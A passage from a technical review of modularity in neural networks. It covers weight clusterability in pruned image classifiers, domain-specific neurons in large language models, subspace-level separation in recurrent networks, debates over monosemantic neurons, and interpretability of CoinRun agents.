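Kumar and colleagues compare a picture, which shows a network's output for every possible input, to everything a language model can do. The comparison proves that networks can behave perfectly on all inputs and still be organised very differently inside. I find it much less convincing as a guide to what large models are usually like.

A network that draws one skull gains little from learning that the skull is symmetric, because it only has to fit each half once. If it had to draw thousands of symmetric faces, treating the sides separately would mean learning every face twice, and sharing would save a great deal of capacity. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether the two sides merge, but they haven't run the experiment.

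The evidence for large models comes mostly from their behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time, although the numbers were the same. We would expect this if it had learned to count different things separately. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have merged the separate methods, or it might have learned enough of them to cover the common cases, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

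The double-addition experiment gives the hypothesis some support beyond pictures, because those networks stayed fractured despite seeing many examples of each sum. Kumar and colleagues note that the separate experts in a mixture of experts might keep different skills from interfering with each other, but might also each have to learn the same principle again. The second could happen in EMO, since documents about physics and finance both need arithmetic but may use different pools of experts. Removing experts can't detect this duplication, because a subset with its own copy of arithmetic still works alone. Detecting it would require retraining the arithmetic in one group of experts and checking whether the other group's sums change too.

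## Clusters in the weights of ordinary trained networks

In the experiments described so far, researchers either chose a task with known parts or changed the training to favour modules. Engineers usually train networks only for accuracy, on data whose parts nobody has listed. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) looked for groups in the weights of image classifiers trained this way. It replaced an earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which had reported the first results.

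### From weights to clusters

Both papers treat each neuron as a node and each weight as a connection whose strength is the weight's absolute value, ignoring signs and biases. They divide the neurons into k groups and score the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(X) / vol(X)

The sum runs over the groups. W(X) is the total strength of the connections that leave group X. The volume, vol(X), is the total strength of all connections to or from neurons in X, counting a connection twice if both its ends are in the group. A network with a low n-cut is highly clusterable.

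In the first section's example of two triangles joined by one connection, each triangle has a volume of 7, and one connection leaves it. The n-cut is therefore 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, k, gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group, here one seventh. An arbitrary division into k equal groups has an n-cut of about k − 1, which is 3 for four groups and 11 for twelve.

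The researchers approximate the best division with spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph to give each neuron k coordinates. Strongly connected neurons tend to get similar coordinates, and the method groups neurons whose coordinates are close.

Like Q, the n-cut needs a baseline. The researchers shuffled the weights within each layer many times, clustered every shuffled network, and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut. Shuffling preserves the sizes of a layer's weights but not their arrangement, so a trained network with a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions is more clustered than its sparsity alone would produce.

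### Digits, clothes and photographs

The 2020 paper trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and shrunken greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). After ordinary training, pruning removed 90% of the weights while training continued. The table shows results for ten networks per setting, each divided into four clusters and compared with 320 shuffles.

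| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that beat all their shuffles, no dropout | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Networks that beat all their shuffles, with dropout | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average n-cut without dropout (shuffles) | 2.00 (2.04) | 1.88 (1.99) | 2.06 (2.00) |
| Average n-cut with dropout (shuffles) | 1.84 (2.04) | 1.73 (2.01) | 1.84 (2.00) |

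Without dropout, clusterability seems to depend heavily on the training data. Half of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than every one of their own shuffles. But the gap between digits and clothes depends on the number of clusters. With seven clusters instead of four, all ten MNIST networks were also more clusterable than their shuffles. Using more clusters barely changed the CIFAR-10 result, but dropout raised the number of networks that were more clusterable than their shuffles from one to nine on the same photographs. These CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers, with a test accuracy of about 42%, so they provide little evidence about how a good network handles photographs.

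With only two clusters, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network was more clusterable than its shuffled versions. The best two-way cut probably just separates early layers from late ones, and shuffling weights within layers hardly affects that.

A trained network can also be more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions by only a small margin. In the most clusterable setting, Fashion-MNIST with dropout, about 43% of a cluster's connection strength led out of it, compared with 50% in the shuffled networks. The 2020 paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Their clusters are much less separate than the groups that Qian and colleagues obtained by adding noise.

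### Pruning and dropout

Filan and colleagues repeated the measurements with twelve clusters and 50 shuffles, and this time also tested the networks before pruning. On MNIST without dropout, pruning lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.88. It lowered the shuffled networks' average almost as much, from 10.17 to 9.18, so most of the change came from having fewer weights. The unpruned networks already had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, so pruning isn't necessary for clusters.

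The arrangement of the remaining weights also contributes to clustering. The trained networks examined still had lower n-cuts than versions in which only the weights that survived pruning were shuffled, so that every neuron kept the same partners.

Penalties on weight size had inconsistent effects. After pruning, MNIST networks trained with an L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. A penalty that favours a few strong connections therefore doesn't necessarily arrange them in clusters, although a connection cost did produce modules in simulated evolution.

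The effect of dropout surprised the researchers. Because dropout can silence any neuron, one might expect a network to spread its connections widely instead of relying on a few neurons. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found a possible explanation in 249 small MNIST networks. They grouped neurons by how similarly they functioned, and dropout increased the modularity of these groups mainly by making the neurons within a group near-copies of one another, so that if one is silenced, another can supply the same information.

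Such copies would probably have similar connections, which could explain the lower n-cuts. If so, the clusters reflect redundancy more than a division of labour. Redundancy may not be the whole explanation, since dropout also produced genuine modules in Qian and colleagues' separable task.

### Larger image networks

Most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. Filan and colleagues treated each detector, or channel, as one node. The results for fully connected networks did not reliably extend to convolutional ones. None of the small convolutional networks they pruned, whether trained on images of digits or clothes, was more clustered than all of its shuffled versions.

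The CIFAR-10 networks used a deeper design called VGG and classified about 90% of the photographs correctly. With dropout and pruning, all five networks were more clusterable than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 6.34 against 7.98. With pruning alone, the networks were on average far less clusterable than their shuffles, with an n-cut of 8.13 against 3.60. Both sets of networks were trained on the same photographs and had nearly the same accuracy.

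Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each network was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, although its n-cut was only about 1% to 7% below their average. This is the best evidence that clusters occur in networks trained for ordinary purposes, but the team had only one copy of each network.

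Inception-V3 was the most clusterable of the six in absolute terms, probably because its designers had divided its layers into parallel branches. *Branch Specialization*, an article about image networks, reports that when a layer has branches, neurons with related functions end up in the same branch. It also reports evidence of similar groupings in networks without branches.

### Clusters that mean nothing

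A low n-cut may not reflect anything about what a network computes. If a neuron uses a ReLU or no nonlinear function, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output. Filan (2024) points out in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that such rescaling can make a network look more clusterable without making it more modular in any real sense.

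The mixed copying network shows how large the effect can be. If all its weights have the same absolute value, its lowest possible n-cut for two groups is 1, which is no better than an arbitrary division gives. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, then doing the reverse for the second, lowers that minimum to about 0.02, and the network still copies both numbers. One cluster contains both inputs and the first hidden neuron, and the other contains both outputs and the second hidden neuron, so neither cluster corresponds to one of the two numbers.

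Ordinary training doesn't reward a low n-cut, so it is unlikely to produce such an extreme case. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be clusterable, they corrected for rescaling, and this worked in fully connected networks.

### Whether clusters do different jobs

The 2020 paper made a first attempt to test the function of clusters by silencing them in a network trained on images of clothes. Some clusters clearly mattered more than random groups of neurons of the same size, but the paper warned that this test gave almost no understanding of what the clusters do.

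Hod, Filan and colleagues then developed automatic tests and applied them to several kinds of image network in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They clustered neurons either by weights or by how strongly their activities correlated. They split the clusters by layer and compared each part with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

One test measured a cluster's importance by how much accuracy the network lost when the researchers ablated that cluster. Unusually many clusters were more important than nearly all the random groups, but on average, clusters were more important than random groups in only 7 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method.

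In another test, Hod and colleagues checked whether each cluster served particular classes. If one cluster recognised cats and another recognised lorries, ablating the first should impair recognition of cats much more than recognition of lorries. They measured the difference between the most and least affected class. In all 20 combinations, the average difference was smaller for clusters than for random groups, so the clusters did not specialise by class.

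The clusters might still divide the network's work by visual features that many classes share, such as curves or textures. To test this, the researchers used gradient descent to create an image that excited each cluster as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly excite all the neurons in a cluster, they probably respond to related features. In the two VGG networks trained on ImageNet, clusters based on weights alone responded roughly 10% to 20% more strongly than random groups of neurons. The increase was much larger in the CIFAR-10 networks when the clusters were based on activity. That is less surprising, because neurons that are usually active together should be easier to excite together.

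*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a later workshop paper by the same team, concluded that image networks are often highly clusterable and locally specialised. The ablations support a weaker claim, because they do not show a double dissociation, and Béna and Goodman found that divided wiring alone doesn't guarantee specialisation.

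Clustering neurons could also miss real modules, which is why Csordás and colleagues looked for functional parts among the weights instead.

### What neurons receive and what they affect

We can group neurons by what they respond to or by which outputs they influence. Suppose two neurons both detect a vertical stroke, but one helps the network answer "1" and the other helps it answer "4". They belong in the same group by the first criterion but not by the second.

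Lange and colleagues tested how often the two groupings agree. They compared what two neurons receive by measuring how much their activities varied together across images and how similarly they reacted to small changes in the pixels. They compared what two neurons affect by measuring how similarly they influenced the outputs and how strongly their effects on the error depended on each other. They also rescaled each of these four measures, which gave eight in total, and found the grouping with the highest Q for each.

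Measures of the same kind usually agreed on which neurons belonged together, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. They agreed only slightly more in trained networks than in untrained ones.

The hypothesis of matching structure is ambiguous, because a network's groups could match separate features of its inputs without matching separate parts of its answer, or the reverse. The n-cut doesn't distinguish the two, because it treats incoming and outgoing weights alike. Lange and colleagues studied only small networks and single neurons, so the two kinds of grouping might agree more in larger networks or in subspaces.

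### The missing measure of the data

Filan and colleagues tried to vary how separable the task was. They put two half-width digits side by side and asked for the last digit of their sum, which a network could compute by recognising each digit separately. In the comparison task, the two digits always matched, and the network had to name that digit. After pruning, the average n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffled average for the sums and 0.11 below it for the matching digits. The hypothesis predicts this larger gap for the sums, which also agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that correlated digits reduce specialisation.

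The same experiment with clothes gave a much smaller difference, 0.41 against 0.35, and the n-cut itself was higher on the task meant to be more separable. Another task required 512 outputs, each a sum of terms such as x², y² and x²y². Networks could compute each term once and reuse it, and after pruning they scored 1.29 below their shuffles. But these networks had only two inputs and many more outputs, so the task's structure may not be the only reason for the gap.

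In a further test, the researchers trained a network on a mix of digits and pictures of vertical lines that it had to count. Its n-cut fell between those of networks trained on either kind of image alone. The researchers had expected it to process the two kinds of image in different places and become more clusterable than both of those networks. Filan later described the results on which datasets promote clusters as "ambiguous" and not predicted by any simple theory.

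The result hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis comes from networks trained on images of random pixels with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, the trained networks were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. With only 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels, and all ten were more clustered than their shuffled versions. Their n-cut, which is lower in more clustered networks, averaged 0.41 below the shuffled average, compared with 0.30 below for ordinary MNIST networks.

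Clusters therefore seem to develop as a network learns, even when the data contain no general pattern. Nothing in this dataset divides the images into a dozen groups, although memorisation could be called separable in the sense that each image can be learned without the others. As with the connection cost in simulated evolution, finding clusters is not enough to show that the task had matching parts.

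None of these studies measured how separable its training data were. The researchers calculated the n-cut from the weights alone and judged by intuition which tasks were separable. Measuring separability requires knowing the variables or sub-tasks in the data. Dorrell and colleagues could check which combinations of values occurred because they had generated their images from six known variables. MNIST contains only pixels and digit labels, and nobody has established whether recognising a digit consists of separate sub-tasks, such as finding loops and strokes. Lange and colleagues note that it isn't obvious that MNIST has a meaningful modular solution. Digits, clothes and photographs also differ in difficulty and in how their pixels vary, so a difference in n-cut between them can't be attributed to separability.

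## Separate functions in language models and recurrent networks

Researchers can test a trained network for separate functions without knowing how separable its training data were. They choose the functions, find the neurons each one depends on, and check whether damaging those neurons leaves the other functions intact. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with 46 tasks and six language models of 24 to 123 billion weights.

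The researchers sorted the tasks into four domains, each drawing on a different network in the human brain. The language tasks include choosing the right verb form for a plural subject. Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic and computer code. Physical tasks involve questions such as whether an object floats, and social tasks involve questions such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The sorting is partly guesswork, because many of these tasks have not been tested on human brains.

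### Finding the neurons behind a task

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues used only pairs for which the model got both answers right.

To find out whether a neuron matters, one could run the original prompt, give that neuron the activity it has on the alternative prompt, and see how much the model's preference for the original answer falls. But these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million such neurons, and testing them one at a time would take too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

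1. Run both prompts and record every neuron's activity just before the answer.
2. Use the gradient to calculate how much a slight increase in each neuron's activity would strengthen the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative.
3. Multiply this slope by the difference between the neuron's two activities, and add up the results over all the pairs in the task.

Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activity raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score for this pair is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it detects the plural but doesn't influence the verb, or if it influences the verb but has the same activity for both prompts.

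Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for each task. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap alone produced groups that roughly matched the four domains.

Two tasks from the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks from different domains share about 6%, whereas random sets of the same size would share 0.1%. The domains are therefore far from completely separate, and even two tasks in the same domain depend mostly on different neurons.

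### Damage within and across domains

The scores are only estimates, because they assume that a neuron's effect grows in proportion to the change in its activity. Han and colleagues therefore tested the selected neurons directly. They ran the model on one task while changing the activities of the top neurons for another. For example, on the division problem "666 / 18 =", they gave the top addition neurons the activities those neurons would have had on "486 / 18 =". If division uses the same neurons, this should push the model towards the wrong answer.

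Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The results differed a good deal between domains:

| Domain | Number of tasks | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on tasks in other domains | Loss when the neurons came from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
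| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. The evidence for a separate social domain is much weaker, and its differences were not statistically significant. Formal reasoning has the most tasks and accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs, so it dominates the headline figure. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be about 19 points.

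The size of the loss also depends on how the neurons are damaged. Replacing a neuron's activity with its value on the alternative prompt gives the model misleading information. In one of the six models, Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activity, which only removes information. The within-domain loss was then 6.2 points for language, 8.0 for formal reasoning and about 2 each for physical and social reasoning, while the cross-domain loss averaged 0.6. The neurons are still specific to their domains, but the model keeps most of its performance without them.

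### Thresholds, prompts and vocabulary

The choice of 0.1% affects how modular the models look. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cut-offs, measuring overlap in all six models and accuracy in one of them:

| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
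| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The difference is significant at every cut-off, so it is not an artifact of the threshold, but it shrinks quickly as the sets grow. Chance explains only part of this, since two random sets of 5% would have an overlap of about 2.6%, well below the 10.2% measured across domains. The most influential neurons are fairly specific to a domain, and the many weaker ones are much more widely shared.

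Prompt design is harder to rule out as an explanation. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, two worked examples followed by a new case, and the scores come only from the last position before the answer. Neurons that help the model pick an answer in this layout could therefore appear in all seven sets. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about a smaller language model, reports that the same kind of score often finds neurons with a general role such as selecting an answer. However, Han and colleagues found that the model uses many of the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in digits and in words, even though the two look very different. Three of the social tasks also use two worked examples, so layout alone would tend to group them with the physical tasks.

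Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary as well. Physical tasks mention materials, for instance, and social tasks mention people and feelings. To check whether this explains the grouping, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences. They grouped the tasks by each measure and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, and the best of the four similarity measures scored 0.39.

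Tasks in the same domain also had higher neuron overlap than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This remaining effect of domain was much smaller when the researchers measured prompt similarity by sentence meaning (a coefficient of 0.14) than when they used any of the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so shared meaning probably explains some of the overlap but not all of it. The neuron scores depend on the change between the two prompts in a pair, which none of the four measures covers.

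### What GPT-2 can rule out

Han and colleagues also ran the procedure on the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million weights. GPT-2 got both answers right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. Its score on the reasoning pairs was below the 25% expected from guessing because it usually ranked the same answer first for both prompts.

Its tasks grouped only weakly by domain, with an effect about half as large as in the least modular of the six large models. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks. They conclude that the separation depends on the model being able to solve the tasks, and that the prompts and method alone don't produce it.

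This is useful evidence, but GPT-2 is an easy test to pass. If a model responds to two prompts in the same way, few neurons can consistently affect which answer it ranks higher, and the top 0.1% may be largely noise. The result makes it unlikely that the method would find four domains in every language model, but it doesn't show whether the groups in a capable model reflect reasoning or the handling of certain answers and layouts.

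A large network with random weights would be another useful comparison, but Han and colleagues report no test on random networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

### Whether separation requires an energy cost

A brain can save energy by using a small, dedicated set of neurons for each kind of task. Han and colleagues point out that language models' training objective doesn't penalise active neurons, and infer that functions can separate without any pressure to save energy.

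Dorrell and colleagues used a different standard for separation, which may explain why their experiments seem to conflict with the language-model result. Their small networks separated "what" from "where" only under constraints that included a penalty on activity. Separation there meant that a neuron carried information about one variable and not the other. In the language models, it means that the most influential neurons overlap more within domains than across them, which can be true of a network that fails the first test.

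The inputs differ too. Every image in the small experiment had both a "what" and a "where", whereas arithmetic and social reasoning often appear in different texts. A neuron that responds to sums may have nothing to respond to in a story about a lost competition, so it can look specialised even without any pressure on the network to separate arithmetic from social reasoning.

Han and colleagues analysed finished models and did not examine how each developer had trained them, so it is also unclear whether training included anything that acts like an energy cost. Dropout, for example, isn't a term in the objective, but Qian and colleagues found that it works much like a penalty on activity and produces modules.

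They suggest interference as the cause instead. Near the end of a detective novel, predicting the next word may require logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once, and signals for these could get mixed up if they shared neurons. Training on one skill could also damage another that used the same neurons. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. Jarvis and colleagues also found that sharing neurons between contexts can make learning faster. One could test the interference explanation by training models on the same kinds of text while varying how often different kinds of reasoning occur in one passage. This would also show whether the structure of the data matters, which comparing six finished models cannot.

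### Three levels of modularity

A network can also separate functions without giving them separate neurons, as the mixed copying network in the first section did. Saha, Bergen and Khosla developed a systematic test for this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They distinguish three levels of modularity:

- At the neuron level, each function has its own neurons.
- At the rotated level, each function has its own subspace, and the subspaces are at right angles.
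- At the linear level, the subspaces can be at other angles.

Each level includes the one before it. The mixed copying network is modular at the rotated level, because its two numbers lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose another network stores a number a along (1, 0) and a number b along (1, 1). The first neuron's activity is then a + b, and the second's is b. No rotation separates the two numbers, because their directions are 45 degrees apart. A linear map can separate them by subtracting the second activity from the first, which gives a, and keeping the second, which is b.

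Linear maps can also stretch some directions far more than others, and two nearly parallel directions are hard to separate without magnifying tiny differences. The researchers therefore limited how uneven the stretching could be.

For each pair of functions, they trained a map to find a subspace sufficient for each function. They then ran the network on new trials, removing one of the two subspaces at every time step, and measured accuracy. Their score is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones. Suppose removing the first subspace lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, and removing the second lowers it by 50 on B and 5 on A. The score is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Negative results count as zero.

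### Networks that learn eleven tasks

The main experiment used a set of tasks that Yang and colleagues introduced to neuroscience in 2019. A recurrent network of 256 neurons learned 11 simple tasks, with a separate input indicating which one to perform. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. Another, which has no computation in common with the first, was to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

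Yang and colleagues compared how much each neuron's activity varied during different tasks. They found distinct groups of neurons in networks that use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is always positive. They found none in networks that use tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, and concluded that those networks lack modular structure. In 2024, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo proposed that networks like these might have functional structure that doesn't line up with individual neurons.

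In the new experiment, 74% of the softplus neurons were specialised for one of the two unrelated tasks, compared with 30% of the tanh neurons, which agrees with what Yang and colleagues had measured. The scores after removing neurons or subspaces were:

| Level | Tanh network | Softplus network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.47 | 0.70 |

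Searching for a better choice of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. (The softplus score is slightly lower for linear subspaces than for rotated ones, although linear maps include rotations, so the search evidently didn't always find the best map.) Yang and colleagues were therefore right that the tanh networks have no clear groups of neurons, but the two tasks still use largely separate parts of the activity. This supports the proposal by Driscoll and colleagues.

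The softplus result also gives some support to Han and colleagues' view that functions can separate without an energy cost. The description of the training includes noise of constant strength but no penalty on activity, and Qian and colleagues' networks stayed mixed with that kind of noise. But the contrast between softplus and tanh fits one part of the energy theory, the requirement that activity can't be negative.

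### Tasks that share a computation

The same softplus and tanh networks did not separate overlapping tasks. In one pair, both tasks required comparing two stimuli, but the second put a delay between them and so also required memory. In another pair, the second task required the same comparison as the first while ignoring a different set of stimuli. Neither pair scored above about 0.05 in either kind of network, even with the most favourable settings.

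This is some of the most direct evidence in trained networks that separation follows the structure of the tasks. Csordás and colleagues' networks, by contrast, learned addition twice, but their two sums had separate inputs and outputs. The delayed and undelayed comparisons use the same inputs and outputs, which makes it easier to share one computation between them.

A flexible map might create a separation that the network doesn't have, so ten tanh networks trained on a different task served as a check. Each network received moving, coloured stimuli and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a context signal. Neither neurons nor rotated subspaces separated the two functions, but linear subspaces did, with a score of about 0.26. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, close to chance, while accuracy on colour stayed at 84%. Random maps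 with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01.

The separation was incomplete. When the researchers removed all activity outside the two subspaces, accuracy fell to about 72% on both motion and colour, so that activity also supports both functions.

These networks also show why decoding a function's information is not enough to identify the directions a network depends on. One direction in the activity predicted the strength of the motion quite well, and another did the same for colour. But removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks evidently didn't depend on them.

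### Grammar, meaning and two kinds of unit

Saha, Bergen and Khosla also looked for separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in three older language models. For each sentence, they generated paraphrases and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. They trained maps on such examples and checked which sentences ended up close together in each subspace. In GPT-2 XL, selecting single units barely separated grammar from meaning, while linear subspaces separated them well.

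This is weaker evidence of separate functions than the recurrent networks provide, because the researchers didn't remove a subspace and test whether the model's grammar or understanding suffered. However, in a control on an image model, maps trained with randomly shuffled labels showed no separation.

This result does not necessarily contradict Han and colleagues, who found domain-specific neurons in language models, because the two studies examined different units. Han and colleagues used neurons inside the layers, after a nonlinear function has acted on each one separately. The grammar experiment used the output of whole layers, which is part of the residual stream, where single units have no special status. Every sentence also has both grammar and meaning, whereas a sum and a story about feelings seldom occur together. Running the grammar experiment on the neurons that Han and colleagues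 used would be informative.

### How clean single neurons are

Researchers long assumed that single neurons in language models respond to too many unrelated things to be useful. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing an image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata disputes this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped gather some of the original evidence for it.

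The essay treats positive and negative activity of a neuron as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in a language model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of the poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary checks and depend on how much importance one gives to weak activity. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

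Cammarata argues that neurons acquire apparently unrelated functions by gradually extending a single original one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If superposition were the explanation, a network short of neurons should combine unrelated features. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks instead covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

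The data alone did not determine how clean the neurons were. Cammarata and others found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of an older image network. After changes to the network's design, but not to its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Earlier, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that small networks could have cleaner neurons without a higher error, depending on which solution training reached.

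Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. Like Lange and colleagues' image networks, this neuron looks different depending on whether one considers its inputs or its effects.

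In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time. A neuron could still contribute one concept at one time and an unrelated one at another, so this doesn't show that each neuron has only one function. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

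### Clean neurons and modules

A neuron with a single function is not necessarily a module, because a network could consist entirely of such neurons and they could all depend on one another. A domain such as formal reasoning could also have its own set of neurons even if each neuron handled several kinds of calculation. To find modules, researchers also need to know how many neurons work together and whether other functions use them.

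In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, the same kind of design as EMO. They found that relatively few neurons matter at any moment. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons at each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one much more important than the others, though some had several unrelated roles.

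*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000.

In the reply, inneratom-ai also found that sorting the inputs can make neurons look more selective. Neurons in an expert responded to few distinct tokens partly because the router sent that expert only certain tokens. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by similarity instead of using the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

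## Interpretability under different training distributions

Even if every neuron has a single role, a researcher still has to work out how the neurons affect one another. Modules would reduce the number of these interactions.

### What modules would save

A network of 1,000 units has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of units that might affect each other. If the units form ten isolated groups of 100, only units in the same group can affect each other, which leaves 10 × 4,950 = 49,500 pairs, about a tenth as many. The reduction is larger for effects that depend on three units at once. The whole network has about 166 million triples, but only 1.6 million of them have all three units in the same group.

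Connections between groups reduce this saving. Suppose k units in each group have connections to other groups, and any of these units might affect any other. Ten groups form 45 pairs of groups, and each adds k² pairs of units, so the total is 49,500 + 45k² pairs of units.

| Units in each group with outside links | Pairs to check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49,500 | 10.1-fold |
| 5 | 50,625 | 9.9-fold |
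| 33 | 98,505 | 5.1-fold |
| 50 | 162,000 | 3.1-fold |
| 100 | 499,500 | none |

If modules exchange information only through a narrow bottleneck, a researcher can study each one almost on its own. Five linking units per group add almost no work, while 33 double it.

Ordinary networks are much less cleanly divided than this. Even in the most clustered of the pruned image networks, about 43% of a cluster's connection strength led out of it. The count also assumes that the researcher already knows where the groups are, and finding them is often the hardest part.

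### Agents trained on more levels

The most direct evidence on how training data affect interpretability comes from a 2020 study by Hilton and colleagues. They trained convolutional networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. The networks learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and strengthening those that led to reward. A program generates the game's levels at random, so the researchers could choose how many different levels a network trained on.

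"Understanding RL Vision" combined the channels of one middle layer into a small number of features, then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the network's estimate of its chance of success. In a network trained on many game levels, some features clearly corresponded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

To test these interpretations, they edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to one kind of object. Each version then played 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that each version failed, by what the character hit:

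| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The two edits form a double dissociation, although the blindness was only partial. Buzzsaws caused the original network to fail 32.20% of levels when they were invisible, which is more than they caused the edited network to fail when they were visible, so the edited network must have had some other way of detecting them.

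Hilton and colleagues found no interpretable features without training on many game levels. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. Their explanation is that a network can memorise a small set of game levels, and the features it uses to do so need not be meaningful on other game levels. One network trained on only 100 game levels seemed to have memorised how long each one takes, and relied on irrelevant background objects.

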